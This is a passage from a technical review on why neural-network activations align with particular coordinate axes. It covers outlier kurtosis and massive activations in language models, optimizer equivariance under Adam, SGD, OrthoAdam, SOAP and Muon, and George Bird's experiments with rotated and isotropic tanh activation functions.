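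The two largest values in one example were about 2,622 and 1,547, while the median was 0.2. A vector of 4,096 coordinates with these two values and otherwise only small ones has a kurtosis of about 2,500. If one token in a thousand looks like this and the other 999 have a kurtosis of exactly 3, the average is about 5.5, well above 3, even though almost no token shows any preference for the axes.

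Reporting the first token separately guards against this. In the largest model that Kaul and colleagues trained the usual way, with 1.4 billion parameters, the kurtosis was 1,656.5 at the first token and still averaged 351.9 at the others. In their smallest model the figures were 313.8 and 77.9. So the first token inflates the effect in these models, but the effect is present without it. The outliers at the later positions may be a separate phenomenon. Using the criteria of Dettmers and colleagues, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them were coordinates where the massive activations occur.

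Researchers now understand fairly well how massive activations arise. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks, usually MLP layers. A gated MLP layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, and for the affected tokens its nonlinearity changes almost nothing. Each output coordinate k is then roughly quadratic in the normalized input x:

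output_k ≈ λ_k (s · x)²

The direction s is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, and λ_k is very large for just a few of them. When a token's input points along s, these coordinates spike together in fixed proportions. Later blocks pass the values along until a block near the end cancels them by adding similar values of opposite sign. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, narrowed the trigger to a single input coordinate of the MLP layer, whose position is fixed for a given model.

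The quadratic formula explains which tokens have massive activations, but not why these activations occupy so few coordinates, a question Elhage and colleagues also asked about outliers. If we rotated the residual stream together with all the matrices attached to it, the same mechanism would produce an equally long vector spread over every coordinate.

### Measurements on newer models

Extreme coordinates are still common in recent models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss, on the same 5,000 text samples. Twenty of the models had massive activations by the 2024 definition, and all of these activations were in the residual stream. Their maximum size differed greatly between model families. The largest activation was 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B but only 122 in one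 Qwen3.5 model.

Chen and colleagues recorded peaks rather than kurtosis, but a peak can also reveal special axes if we compare it with the other coordinates of the same token. If the coordinates were Gaussian, the largest of trillions would be only about 11 times the median magnitude. Three of the four models that failed the definition still had residual-stream peaks between roughly 180 and 570 times the median. These peaks missed the cutoff for "massive", but a random basis would not produce them. In the fourth, the smallest Qwen3.5 model, the peak was in the output of the final normalization layer, where learned gains could have enlarged it.

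Fewer kurtosis values are available for recent models, and most come from work on quantization, the storage of models in low precision. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an excess kurtosis of 1,818.56 for a standard model trained with Adam.

The choice of tokens probably explains some apparent disagreements. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) gives a maximum of around 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which matches the 7,968 that Chen and colleagues measured. But it gives only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues list among the models with massive activations. A measurement that leaves out the first token could easily miss these activations.

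Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found massive activations outside language models too, in image classifiers including a ResNet and a simple MLP with residual connections. Massive activations are also not easy to prevent by changing the architecture. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel from which they produced their answers, but training still created the same kind of first-token outlier inside that channel.

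### What outliers leave open about ordinary coordinates

A high kurtosis shows that some axes are special, but there may be only a few of them. In the worked example, the kurtosis of 74 came entirely from one coordinate. The other 1,279 have a kurtosis of 3 without it and look the same in any basis. The 20 to 60 outlier coordinates that Elhage and colleagues counted were at most 5 percent of the residual stream, so a high average kurtosis is weak evidence about the other 95 percent. One could check the rest by removing the outliers and recomputing the kurtosis.

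Outlier coordinates can also matter a great deal to a model without carrying information about the text. Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest coordinates of a small GPT to zero, and its accuracy fell from 63 to 26 percent. With four random coordinates it did not fall at all. But the experiments on LLaMA2-7B in 2024 show why zeroing is a poor test of content:

| Change to the four massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
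|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Set to their average values | 5.47 | 68.94% |

These values must be large for the model to work well, but it works just as well if they are the same for every input, so Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as constant biases. Other outliers vary with the text. The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes evidence that the size of some outlier coordinates is closely related to how often a token occurred in the training data.

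Conversely, a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that no axis is special. Elhage and colleagues warn that it could also occur if the features had Gaussian strengths. Suppose every neuron carried exactly one feature, and the strengths were independent and Gaussian with equal variance. Each neuron would be meaningful, but the activations would have the same distribution in every rotated basis, so no statistic of the activations alone could identify the axes. Elhage and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, because many features seem to be absent from most inputs, which gives their strengths heavy tails. To recognize such a case, a researcher would have to relate single coordinates to properties of the text, for instance with readouts restricted to a few coordinates.

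## Testing the optimizer: Adam against rotation-equivariant training

Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam causes the special axes in the residual stream. If so, training the same model with an optimizer that has no preferred axes should make the special axes disappear.

### One step with each optimizer

Let w be the vector of all a network's weights, and let g be the gradient, which holds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps against the gradient, with a learning rate η:

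w ← w − ηg

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The squaring, the root and the division act on each coordinate separately. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

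Now describe the same problem in rotated coordinates, w′ = Rw. By the chain rule, the gradient becomes Rg. The SGD step in the new coordinates is

w′ − ηRg = R(w − ηg),

so it makes no difference whether we rotate before or after the step. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give this proof and note that it extends to SGD with momentum. It fails for Adam, because squaring the coordinates of Rg is not the same as rotating the squares of g.

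A first step with gradient (3, 1) makes the difference concrete. On the first step, m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so Adam divides each coordinate by its own size and keeps only the sign. Leaving out the factor −η, the steps are:

```
gradient in the native basis:    (3, 1)
  SGD step:                      (3, 1)
  Adam step:                     (1, 1)

gradient after a 45° rotation:   (1.41, 2.83)
  SGD step:                      (1.41, 2.83)  -> rotated back: (3, 1)
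  Adam step:                     (1, 1)        -> rotated back: (1.41, 0)
```

SGD moves along (3, 1) in either basis. Adam moves diagonally in one basis and along the first axis in the other. It does keep some symmetry, because reordering the weights or flipping their signs makes no difference to it, as Maes and colleagues point out.

### Why an equivariant optimizer leaves the orientation random

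To rotate the residual stream by a matrix O, we replace every matrix B that writes to it with OB, every matrix A that reads from it with AOᵀ, and each token's embedding e with Oe. Together, these changes rotate the weights and preserve the sum of their squares, so SGD commutes with them.

Suppose that three conditions hold:

1. The architecture is symmetric, meaning that the loss at Tw equals the loss at w for every batch of data.
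2. The starting weights are rotation-invariant, meaning that Tw₀ is as likely a start as w₀. Independent Gaussian weights satisfy this if they have the same variance within each matrix.
3. The optimizer commutes with T.

Compare a run that starts from w₀ with a run that starts from Tw₀ and sees the same batches. We can show by induction that the second run is always a rotated copy of the first:

1. At the start, the weights are w₀ and Tw₀.
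2. Suppose that after t steps they are wₜ and Twₜ. Because the loss is the same at both points, and at all corresponding points around them, the gradient in the second run is Tgₜ.
3. The next SGD step takes the second run to Twₜ − ηTgₜ = T(wₜ − ηgₜ), which is T times the new weights of the first run.
4. The trained models therefore also differ only by T. Since the two starts were equally likely, so are the two trained models.

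This holds for every rotation O, so the orientation of the trained stream is random. If a direction u represents some feature after one run, Ou would have represented it after an equally likely run, so any direction could have represented that feature.

The expected kurtosis is again close to 3, but we have now derived the random orientation instead of assuming it. If we ignore the subtraction of the mean, the exact value for a uniformly random direction in n dimensions is 3n/(n + 2), or 2.995 for 1,280 coordinates. A single run could line up with the axes by chance, but that is extremely unlikely in so many dimensions.

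### Training details that keep or break the symmetry

Real training runs include more than the bare SGD update, and some of the additions break one of the three conditions.

| Training detail | Keeps the symmetry? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Yes | The average of rotated gradients is the rotated average |
| Weight decay | Yes | It multiplies all weights by the same number |
| Clipping the gradient's length | Yes | A rotation preserves length |
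| Clipping each coordinate | No | Clipping (3, 1) at 1 gives (1, 1) |
| A different learning rate for each matrix | Yes | T does not mix weights from different matrices |
| One gain for a whole normalization layer | Yes | It scales all directions equally |
| A separate gain for each coordinate | No | Each gain belongs to one axis |
| Dropout on the residual stream | No | It sets individual coordinates to zero |

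Separate gains for each coordinate are easy to overlook because they usually all start at 1, which treats every direction alike. The first update changes each gain by a different amount, and after that the stored model has special axes, even if it is trained with SGD.

The condition on the starting weights also matters. If someone trained a model with Adam and then switched to SGD, the features would already have an orientation, and nothing in SGD would specifically preserve or remove their alignment with the axes.

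### Replacing Adam with SGD

Caples and Neuhaus (2024) compared Adam with SGD plus momentum by training a 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic children's stories. The excess kurtosis of the residual stream climbed during training with Adam and ended above 100, but stayed at about 0 throughout training with SGD.

SGD trains transformers poorly, and outliers grow as training progresses, so a model trained with SGD might have few outliers only because it is badly trained. Caples and Neuhaus therefore trained the SGD model until it reached the same loss as the Adam model, which took about 16 times as many steps. This was practical because the Adam model trained in less than 15 minutes on a single GPU.

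It is much harder to do this for a larger model. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, left SGD out of their language-model experiments because it did not train GPT-style models effectively in their setting. Kaul and colleagues did include it, in models with 130 million parameters and a single gain per normalization layer, and gave the SGD runs eight times as many steps:

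| Optimizer | Training length | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1× | 26.6 | 140.0 |
| RMSProp | 1× | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | 8× | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | 8× | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 1× | 26.8 | 3.0 |

SGD without momentum had low kurtosis but predicted text much worse, so its low kurtosis may only reflect poor training. Poor training can't explain the result for SGD with momentum, which predicted text better than Adam and still had a kurtosis of only 5.0. RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the momentum, produced clear outliers, so the per-coordinate scaling seems to cause them.

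He and colleagues avoided the problem another way, by training a plain MLP image classifier on a task where SGD learns as fast as Adam. SGD produced weaker outliers than Adam there too.

### Running Adam along other axes

SGD differs from Adam both in its symmetry and in lacking adaptive step sizes. OrthoAdam, which Kaul and colleagues designed, is a better control. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q, performs Adam's calculations on the result, and multiplies the step by Qᵀ, so the step sizes still adapt, but along random axes.

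For any particular Q, OrthoAdam favours some directions, but a rotated copy of Q is just as likely as Q itself, so the induction argument still applies if we rotate Q along with the weights. The result in the table fits this argument, with kurtosis falling from 140 to 3.0 for the same training length and almost the same perplexity. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and a modified attention function together reduced kurtosis to 3.1 at the first token and 3.0 elsewhere.

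The outliers returned, however, when Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but changed other parts of the model. Kurtosis was 380.9 with a separate gain for each coordinate and 188.4 with standard LayerNorm. Separate gains are therefore not necessary for outliers, but they can produce them even when the optimizer does not work along the native axes.

A third result is harder to explain. All the runs in the table used the modified attention function, which lets a head attend to nothing. When Kaul and colleagues restored the standard function, the kurtosis under OrthoAdam rose to 323.0. Rotating the residual stream with its weights does not change attention scores, so by symmetry the kurtosis should be 3 here too. Something else in the training setup must have favoured the native axes. Rounding is one candidate, since standard attention occurs with very large activations at the first token, but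 the experiment does not identify the cause.

#### A basis that follows the gradients

He and colleagues tested SOAP, which runs Adam in a basis computed from the gradients. For a weight matrix with gradient G, part of this basis consists of the eigenvectors of a running average of GGᵀ. If a rotation turns G into OG, then GGᵀ becomes O(GGᵀ)Oᵀ, and the eigenvectors rotate by O as well. The gradient therefore has the same coordinates in the new eigenbasis as in the old one, so Adam computes the same step. Converting that step back to the weight matrix's coordinates gives O times the update that SOAP would have made without the rotation. The order and signs of the eigenvectors are arbitrary, but they don't affect the final update.

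They trained a model with 125 million parameters in several versions, changing one setting after another:

| Setting | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW (Adam with separate weight decay) | 16.00 | 25.6 |
| Dropout removed | 15.53 | 46.7 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 15.40 | 61.4 |
| ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 15.19 | 43.6 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW, with ε back at 10⁻⁸ | 14.80 | 5.1 |

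The model with the fewest outliers also predicted text best, which again rules out poor training as the explanation. This kurtosis is the different measure noted earlier, with a minimum of 1, and for a randomly oriented stream it should lie between about 1 and 3, depending on how many directions the activations occupy. The value of 5.1 is a little above that range, perhaps because the model's LayerNorm still had separate gains. In an architecture without the usual normalization layers, switching to SOAP reduced the kurtosis from 12.0 to 1.2.

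SOAP was less effective in a model with gated attention, where it lowered the kurtosis only from 28.8 to 16.7, about as much as raising ε did.

Raising ε moves Adam gradually towards SGD. When ε is much larger than √v̂, the step is close to m̂/ε, which follows the averaged gradient. In a model with 7 billion parameters, raising ε to 10⁻⁵ cut the peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but slowed training considerably.

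The learning rate is another confound. He and colleagues found that lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced the outliers without slowing training, so a comparison between two optimizers can partly reflect how well each was tuned. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* (2025), tuning the learning rate alone can make a commonly used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast.

#### What Adam gains from the native basis

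Maes and colleagues tested whether Adam, in turn, depends on the native basis to train well. They computed gradients as usual, rotated them, calculated Adam's step in the rotated space, and rotated the step back. A full rotation matrix for 124 million weights would be far too large to store, so they shuffled the weights and applied a smaller random rotation to each block.

When the rotation mixed weights from the entire network, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained 16 percent more slowly, and a vision transformer trained 96 percent more slowly. ResNet-50, an image classifier for which SGD already works well, was hardly affected. Rotations within single layers slowed training less than rotations across the whole network.

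Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron, keeping neurons separate from each other, did no significant damage and slightly improved GPT-2. Adam also did better in a basis taken from the singular value decomposition of each layer's gradient, and updated every 200 steps, than in the native basis. The native basis is therefore better for Adam than a random one, but it is not the best available.

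These experiments measured training speed, and most of the slowdown caused by the global rotation may have nothing to do with neurons. Gradients can differ greatly in size between layers, and a rotation across layers prevents Adam from adjusting to this. This explanation would also fit the near-equal perplexity of OrthoAdam, which rotates each parameter tensor separately with its own random matrix.

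### Muon's orthogonalized update

Muon, an optimizer from 2024, treats a layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of numbers. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that a version of Muon trained the trillion-parameter language model Kimi K2. Muon is the first widely used alternative to Adam for large language models that is equivariant to rotations of the residual stream.

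Muon averages the gradients into a momentum matrix M and takes its singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the strength of each direction. Muon discards the strengths and uses UVᵀ as the step:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ

If we rotate the layer's outputs by an orthogonal matrix L and its inputs by another, R, then M becomes LMR. This equals (LU)Σ(VᵀR), which is still a singular value decomposition because LU and RᵀV have perpendicular unit columns. The new step is therefore LUVᵀR, the old step with the same rotations applied. *Muon-C* (Qing and Li, 2026) states this as a general property of the orthogonalized update.

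If we treat the earlier gradient (3, 1) as a one-column matrix, its only singular value is √10, so Muon's step is (3, 1)/√10, or about (0.95, 0.32). This step points along the gradient in any basis, whereas Adam's step was (1, 1).

In practice, Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few Newton–Schulz iterations, which combine products such as XXᵀX. These products are also rotation-equivariant, since (LXR)(LXR)ᵀ(LXR) = L(XXᵀX)R for orthogonal L and R. Rotating the residual stream only multiplies each weight matrix on the left or right, so Muon's step rotates in the same way. This would not generally hold for a rotation that mixes weights from different layers.

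Qing and Li also emphasize that the result depends on which numbers are grouped into one matrix. If a programmer split a matrix into blocks along the coordinates of the stream and orthogonalized each block separately, Muon would commute only with rotations within each block.

Most models trained with Muon still use Adam for some parameters. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* lists embeddings and biases as typical cases. The embeddings matter most here because they write directly into the residual stream and Adam adjusts each of their coordinates separately.

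Some variants of Muon deliberately reintroduce special axes. *DGA-Muon* (2026) describes NorMuon as the most widely adopted adaptive variant. NorMuon rescales the update for each output neuron separately, and in a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the output neurons are the stream's coordinates. So we cannot infer that training was rotation-equivariant just because the optimizer is called Muon.

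### Outliers in models trained with Muon

In their work on outlier-safe pre-training, Park and colleagues set out to remove every source of special axes they could identify. Their models had 1.4 billion parameters and the LLaMA architecture. Besides replacing Adam with Muon, they made two changes to the model:

- They gave each normalization layer a single gain.
- They added a trainable matrix after the embeddings and another before the output layer. These matrices, which they call embedding projections, spread any outliers from the Adam-trained embeddings over many coordinates.

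The following results are from runs on 100 billion tokens:

| Optimizer for most matrices | Optimizer for embeddings | Gains | Embedding projections | Perplexity | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | Separate | No | 11.4 | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | Separate | No | 11.4 | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Adam | Separate | Yes | 12.3 | 703.23 |
| Muon | Muon | Separate | No | 11.7 | 361.35 |
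| Muon | Adam | Single | No | 11.2 | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | Single | Yes | 11.2 | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam with Muon in the usual way reduced the excess kurtosis by only 13 percent. It came close to 0 only when Park and colleagues also removed the other causes.

We would expect this pattern from the symmetry argument. Separate gains create special axes in the architecture, and training the embeddings with Adam creates them in the optimizer. The embedding projection solves the second problem by separating the embeddings' coordinates from the stream's. When we rotate the stream, the projection matrix can absorb the rotation, leaving the embeddings unchanged. The projection starts as a random orthogonal matrix, so no orientation has an advantage.

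If the argument is right, using Muon on all matrices, including the embeddings, with single gains and no projections should also give an excess near 0. Park and colleagues did not run this combination, and it would be a useful check.

The full version still had no outliers after training on a trillion tokens. It also lacked the large activations at the first token and at punctuation marks, although many attention heads still concentrated on the first token. A model of this size can therefore be competitive without Adam or outliers.

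Muon makes less difference when it only fine-tunes an existing model. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Adam and with Muon on eight benchmarks. Muon gave lower activation kurtosis on four, Adam gave slightly lower kurtosis on two, and the other two were nearly tied. This is unsurprising because a pretrained model already has an orientation, which violates the condition on the starting weights.

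Muon and Adam also produce models that differ in other ways, which weakens comparisons between them. Ruan and colleagues found that Muon's activations spread more evenly over many directions, and differences like this could cause a moderate difference in kurtosis. An excess kurtosis of 0.04 is much more informative, because it matches a prediction for random orientation that does not depend on what the model has learned.

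### From separate step sizes to aligned activations

Adam can favour the axes because it isn't rotation-equivariant, but that doesn't explain why large features end up on single coordinates. In the example with gradient (3, 1), Adam's first step in the native basis went along the diagonal, as far as possible from both axes.

Over many steps, though, Adam can strongly favour signals that lie along one axis. Suppose one weight's gradient is always 0.01, while a second weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −1. For the first weight, m̂ and √v̂ are both 0.01, so Adam moves it by a full η each step. The second weight moves back and forth with no net progress.

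If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, both coordinates contain the noise. Each has an average gradient of about 0.007 and a typical size of about 0.71, so Adam moves by only about 0.01η per step in each. Adam now follows the weak but consistent signal about 70 times more slowly, because the signal shares both coordinates with the noise. SGD would move at the same speed in both cases.

This suggests that, of the ways a network could represent something, Adam most quickly strengthens those that use coordinates with little noise. Two observations are consistent with this idea. Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their Adam-trained models were attached to the outlier coordinates. Maes and colleagues found that v̂ became much more similar across weights under a random global rotation, leaving less variation for Adam to exploit. But a two-weight example is much simpler than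 a transformer, and neither observation shows that this effect creates the outliers.

He and colleagues approached the question from the activations instead. Let X hold the activations of d neurons for n inputs, scaled so that their mean square is 1, and let K be their version of kurtosis. Then

d·K + (1/n²) Σᵢ≠ⱼ (XᵀX)²ᵢⱼ = (1/n²) Σ (XXᵀ)²,

where the last sum runs over all entries of the matrix. The right side depends only on how similar the activation vectors of different inputs are, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. If a layer represents all inputs in much the same way, the right side is large, and the left side must be large as well. Either a few neurons are outliers, which raises K, or many neurons are correlated, which raises the second term.

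The extreme case is a layer that produces the same vector for every input. If the vector is (√d, 0, …, 0), K has its maximum value of d. If it is (1, 1, …, 1), K is only 1 and the correlations make up the rest. Both vectors have the same length, so one is a rotation of the other.

In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, He and colleagues found the highest kurtosis, over 1,000, in the layer whose inputs had become most alike, with an average similarity above 0.8. The link between similarity and outliers depended on whether the optimizer scaled coordinates separately. Similar inputs may create a large shared component, while the optimizer influences whether that component is concentrated in a few neurons or spread over many. He and colleagues also calculated how one training step changes K and found that the increase came mainly from terms with higher powers of the learning rate, which fits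 the finding that large learning rates make outliers worse.

The evidence that Adam contributes to the special axes is much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of how it does so. None of these results derives alignment from Adam's update rule. Caples and Neuhaus listed the exact mechanism as an open question, and later results have narrowed the possibilities without settling it.

### MLP neurons under the same optimizers

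Almost all these measurements are of the residual stream. The result on random orientation does not apply to the hidden layer of an MLP, because the activation function breaks the symmetry that the proof requires. A model trained with SGD or Muon can therefore have no special axes in its residual stream but still have them in its MLP hidden layers.

A residual stream with no outliers is therefore not evidence that the MLP neurons are arbitrary directions. Adam and the activation function may also both favour the MLP neurons. Changing the optimizer could remove at most Adam's share of the effect, so measuring the activation function's share requires changing the activation function.

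## Testing the activation function: moving or removing its special axes

If an elementwise activation function makes the neuron axes special, changing the function's axes should change which directions the activations align with. One test applies the function along different axes and checks whether the activations align with those instead. Another uses a function with no special directions and checks whether the alignment disappears. George Bird of the University of Manchester has run both tests on small networks.

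### Functions with other axes, or with none

An ordinary tanh layer squashes each coordinate separately into the range from −1 to 1. To move its axes, choose another set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ and squash the component of x along each one:

σ_B(x) = tanh(b₁ · x) b₁ + … + tanh(bₙ · x) bₙ

If B is the matrix with these vectors as its columns, then σ_B(x) = B tanh(Bᵀx). The function rotates its input, applies tanh to each coordinate, and rotates the result back.

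An isotropic activation function has no axes at all. It keeps the direction of its input and changes only the length, using some function g:

f(x) = g(|x|) · x/|x|

Such a function commutes with every rotation R, because |Rx| = |x|:

f(Rx) = g(|Rx|) · Rx/|Rx|

= g(|x|) · Rx/|x| = R f(x)

The next weight matrix can therefore undo any rotation of the layer, and the neurons are as exchangeable as those of a linear network. Isotropic tanh, the version Bird uses most, takes g = tanh. It agrees exactly with ordinary tanh along the neuron axes and differs elsewhere:

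| Input (length 1) | Ordinary tanh | Length | Isotropic tanh | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.76, 0) | 0.76 | (0.76, 0) | 0.76 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.54, 0.66) | 0.85 | (0.46, 0.61) | 0.76 |

### Counting activations with a rotating spotlight

To find out whether activations follow a function's axes, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* counts how many of them lie near each direction in a plane:

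1. Choose two of the function's special directions, which together span a plane.
2. Point a probe vector along one of them and turn it through a full circle within the plane. Only the probe rotates. The network and its activations stay as they are.
3. At each angle, count the fraction of activation vectors within a fixed angle of the probe, for example 26 degrees. Their lengths do not matter.
4. Repeat this for every pair of special directions and plot the fraction against the probe's angle.

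A peak where the probe points along a special direction means activations cluster around that direction. If the peaks fall midway between special directions, the activations cluster between them, which Bird calls anti-alignment. A flat curve means the activations are spread evenly over the probed directions. Chance is unlikely to produce a peak in a wide layer. With 24 neurons, a uniformly random vector lies within 26 degrees of the probe less than once in a billion draws.

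The networks were autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it. Bird trained them on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs), and measured a compressed layer of 10 or 24 neurons. A classifier would have been less suitable because its output layer gives each class its own axis. Bird also avoided other sources of special axes by using Gaussian starting weights, no normalization layers, and SGD with momentum. In the smaller networks, no activation function squashed the vectors before the measured layer, so any alignment there had to come from training.

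After training, the activations clustered around the directions Bird had chosen for the function. The same count showed no comparable clustering in a random basis or along the neuron axes, and there was no alignment before training.

### What a rotated tanh can reveal

Part of this result can be derived without an experiment. Since σ_B(x) = B tanh(Bᵀx), the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb B and Bᵀ, which leaves an ordinary tanh network. Gaussian starting weights and SGD with momentum have no preferred axes, so training a network with moved axes is equivalent to training an ordinary one and rotating the result. If ordinary tanh networks align with their neurons, networks with moved axes must align with the chosen directions.

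The experiment shows that tanh makes activations align with its axes, which the symmetry argument can't establish. It also checks that nothing else in the setup favours the stored coordinates. Under Adam, the equivalence would not hold, and it would be unclear which axes the activations follow.

The strength of the alignment varied a lot between planes. In the main example, with 24 neurons, the peaks in some planes contained around 90 percent of the MNIST test images, while the peaks in many others contained close to none. Nearly all the images must have lain within 26 degrees of a single direction. That looks more like one large component shared by all images than 24 neurons with a feature each. MNIST images have mostly the same black background, which could produce such a component.

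Bird looked for meaning in single directions, using a variant of the count that subtracts the vectors on the opposite side. One direction in a CIFAR network separated ships and aeroplanes from frogs, horses and deer, and Bird interprets it as distinguishing sky or water from woodland. The examples were hand-picked and their labels subjective, and other directions showed no such pattern. The examples suggest that some of the special directions carry interpretable content, but they don't show how many do.

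### Activations that avoid the special directions

Bird's generalized tanh also allows arrangements that no rotation of the ordinary axes can produce. It spreads m unit vectors as evenly as possible and lets each contribute only when the input has a positive component along it. For n neurons, m = 2n gives the usual axes, counted in both directions and rotated. With m = n + 1, the vectors form a simplex, which in two dimensions is three directions 120 degrees apart. A larger m gives more special directions than there are axes. (A correction term keeps the function equal to tanh along each of them.)

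The equivalence with an ordinary tanh network does not cover these cases, so their outcomes were harder to predict:

| Special directions | Neurons | Network | Angle of the spotlight | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48, rotated axes | 24 | Small, MNIST | 26° | Cluster around them |
| 20, rotated axes | 10 | Large, CIFAR | 37° | Cluster around them, more loosely |
| 20, rotated axes | 10 | Large, MNIST | 37° | Mostly cluster around them, but avoid them in a few planes |
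| 25, simplex | 24 | Small, CIFAR | 37° | Avoid them |
| 40 | 10 | Large, MNIST | 37° | Cluster around them |
| 96 | 24 | Large, MNIST | 53° | Avoid them, with a very diffuse pattern |

With every simplex function that Bird tested in small networks, the activations avoided the simplex directions, but in large networks they clustered around those directions. Bird doesn't have a firm explanation. One suggestion is that capacity matters. Ten neurons have 20 axis directions, counting both signs, but 1,024 diagonals of the form (±1, …, ±1). A network that uses the diagonals could keep more patterns apart, but the patterns would interfere with each other more.

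These results support the claim that the activation function determines which directions matter, but they weaken the inference that activations will therefore align with single neurons. If a layer's activations systematically avoid the axes, the axes are still special, but a typical activation involves many neurons at once.

### Removing the axes

In a second set of experiments, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (Bird, 2025) compared ordinary tanh with isotropic tanh. The networks were again autoencoders trained with momentum SGD on CIFAR and MNIST. Most had 18, 24 or 32 neurons per hidden layer and up to three additional hidden layers. Bird trained five networks with each function for 125 epochs and kept everything else identical.

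This time Bird projected the activations onto the plane of each pair of neuron axes, kept those with more than three quarters of their length in that plane, and overlaid the plots. With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered during training into narrow beams along the axes or the diagonals between them. With isotropic tanh, they mostly formed a smooth ring. Removing the function's axes therefore removed the alignment, though some of the deeper isotropic networks still developed clusters, generally at other angles.

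In the 18-neuron networks, the number of points that passed the filter rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh but stayed near 2,000 with isotropic tanh. Bird concludes that the great majority of activations in the tanh networks had aligned. The count does not establish this, because it includes the same image several times. Eighteen neurons give 153 planes, and a vector on one axis lies in 17 of them, so the 200,000 points could come from as few as about 12,000 images, a minority of the training set. The hundredfold increase is still hard to attribute to anything other than the activation function.

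The method also has trouble with vectors that involve many neurons. With 18 neurons, the diagonal (1, 1, …, 1) has only a third of its length in any one plane, so the filter discards it. Several tanh networks produced nearly empty plots, and Bird takes this as a sign that their activations lie along such diagonals. He may be right, but if both dense beams and empty plots support the hypothesis, few outcomes could count against it. A statistic that detects diagonals directly would settle these cases. Bird judged all the plots by eye and accepts that numerical measures would strengthen the conclusion.

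For the isotropic networks, the symmetry argument for equivariant optimizers already predicts a random orientation. Some of their plots showed faint alignment, but Bird traced it to the method by applying the same projection to random Gaussian data, which produced similar patterns. Every plane that contains a given axis includes the vectors near that axis, so overlaying the planes amplifies chance fluctuations there.

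#### Leaky ReLU and the diagonals

Tanh flattens out for large inputs, which might cause the beams regardless of its symmetry. Bird therefore repeated the comparison with leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. Leaky ReLU also produced narrow beams, but an isotropic counterpart did not.

In the layer before the first activation function, beams in the leaky ReLU networks usually lay along a single diagonal, where two neurons have equal values. Unlike tanh, leaky ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently. When Bird built versions of leaky ReLU that treat them alike, the beams lay mostly along the axes, as they often did with tanh. The function's symmetry seems to affect where the beams form, though Bird does not rule out other differences between the functions.

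#### How a later function can shape an earlier layer

In many of these experiments the measured layer comes before the activation function, so the function can influence it only through the gradients. Let z be the pre-activation, r its length, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the function's output. Bird calculates how one SGD step on the preceding weights changes z for the same input. Up to a common factor, the changes are:

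- Elementwise tanh: −tanh′(z) ⊙ g, which scales each coordinate of g by that coordinate's own slope.
- Isotropic tanh: −tanh′(r) g∥ − (tanh(r)/r) g⊥, where g∥ is the part of g along z and g⊥ is the rest.

Take z = (2, 0) and g = (1, 1), then rotate both by 45 degrees:

```
                      original           rotated by 45°
z                     (2, 0)             (1.41, 1.41)
g                     (1, 1)             (0, 1.41)
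elementwise change    length 1.00        length 0.30
isotropic change      length 0.49        length 0.49
```

With elementwise tanh, activations move at different speeds depending on how they lie relative to the axes. Bird argues that over many steps this could cause activations to accumulate in certain regions. The calculation covers one step in one layer and does not predict whether they accumulate on the axes or on the diagonals.

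### The cost in accuracy

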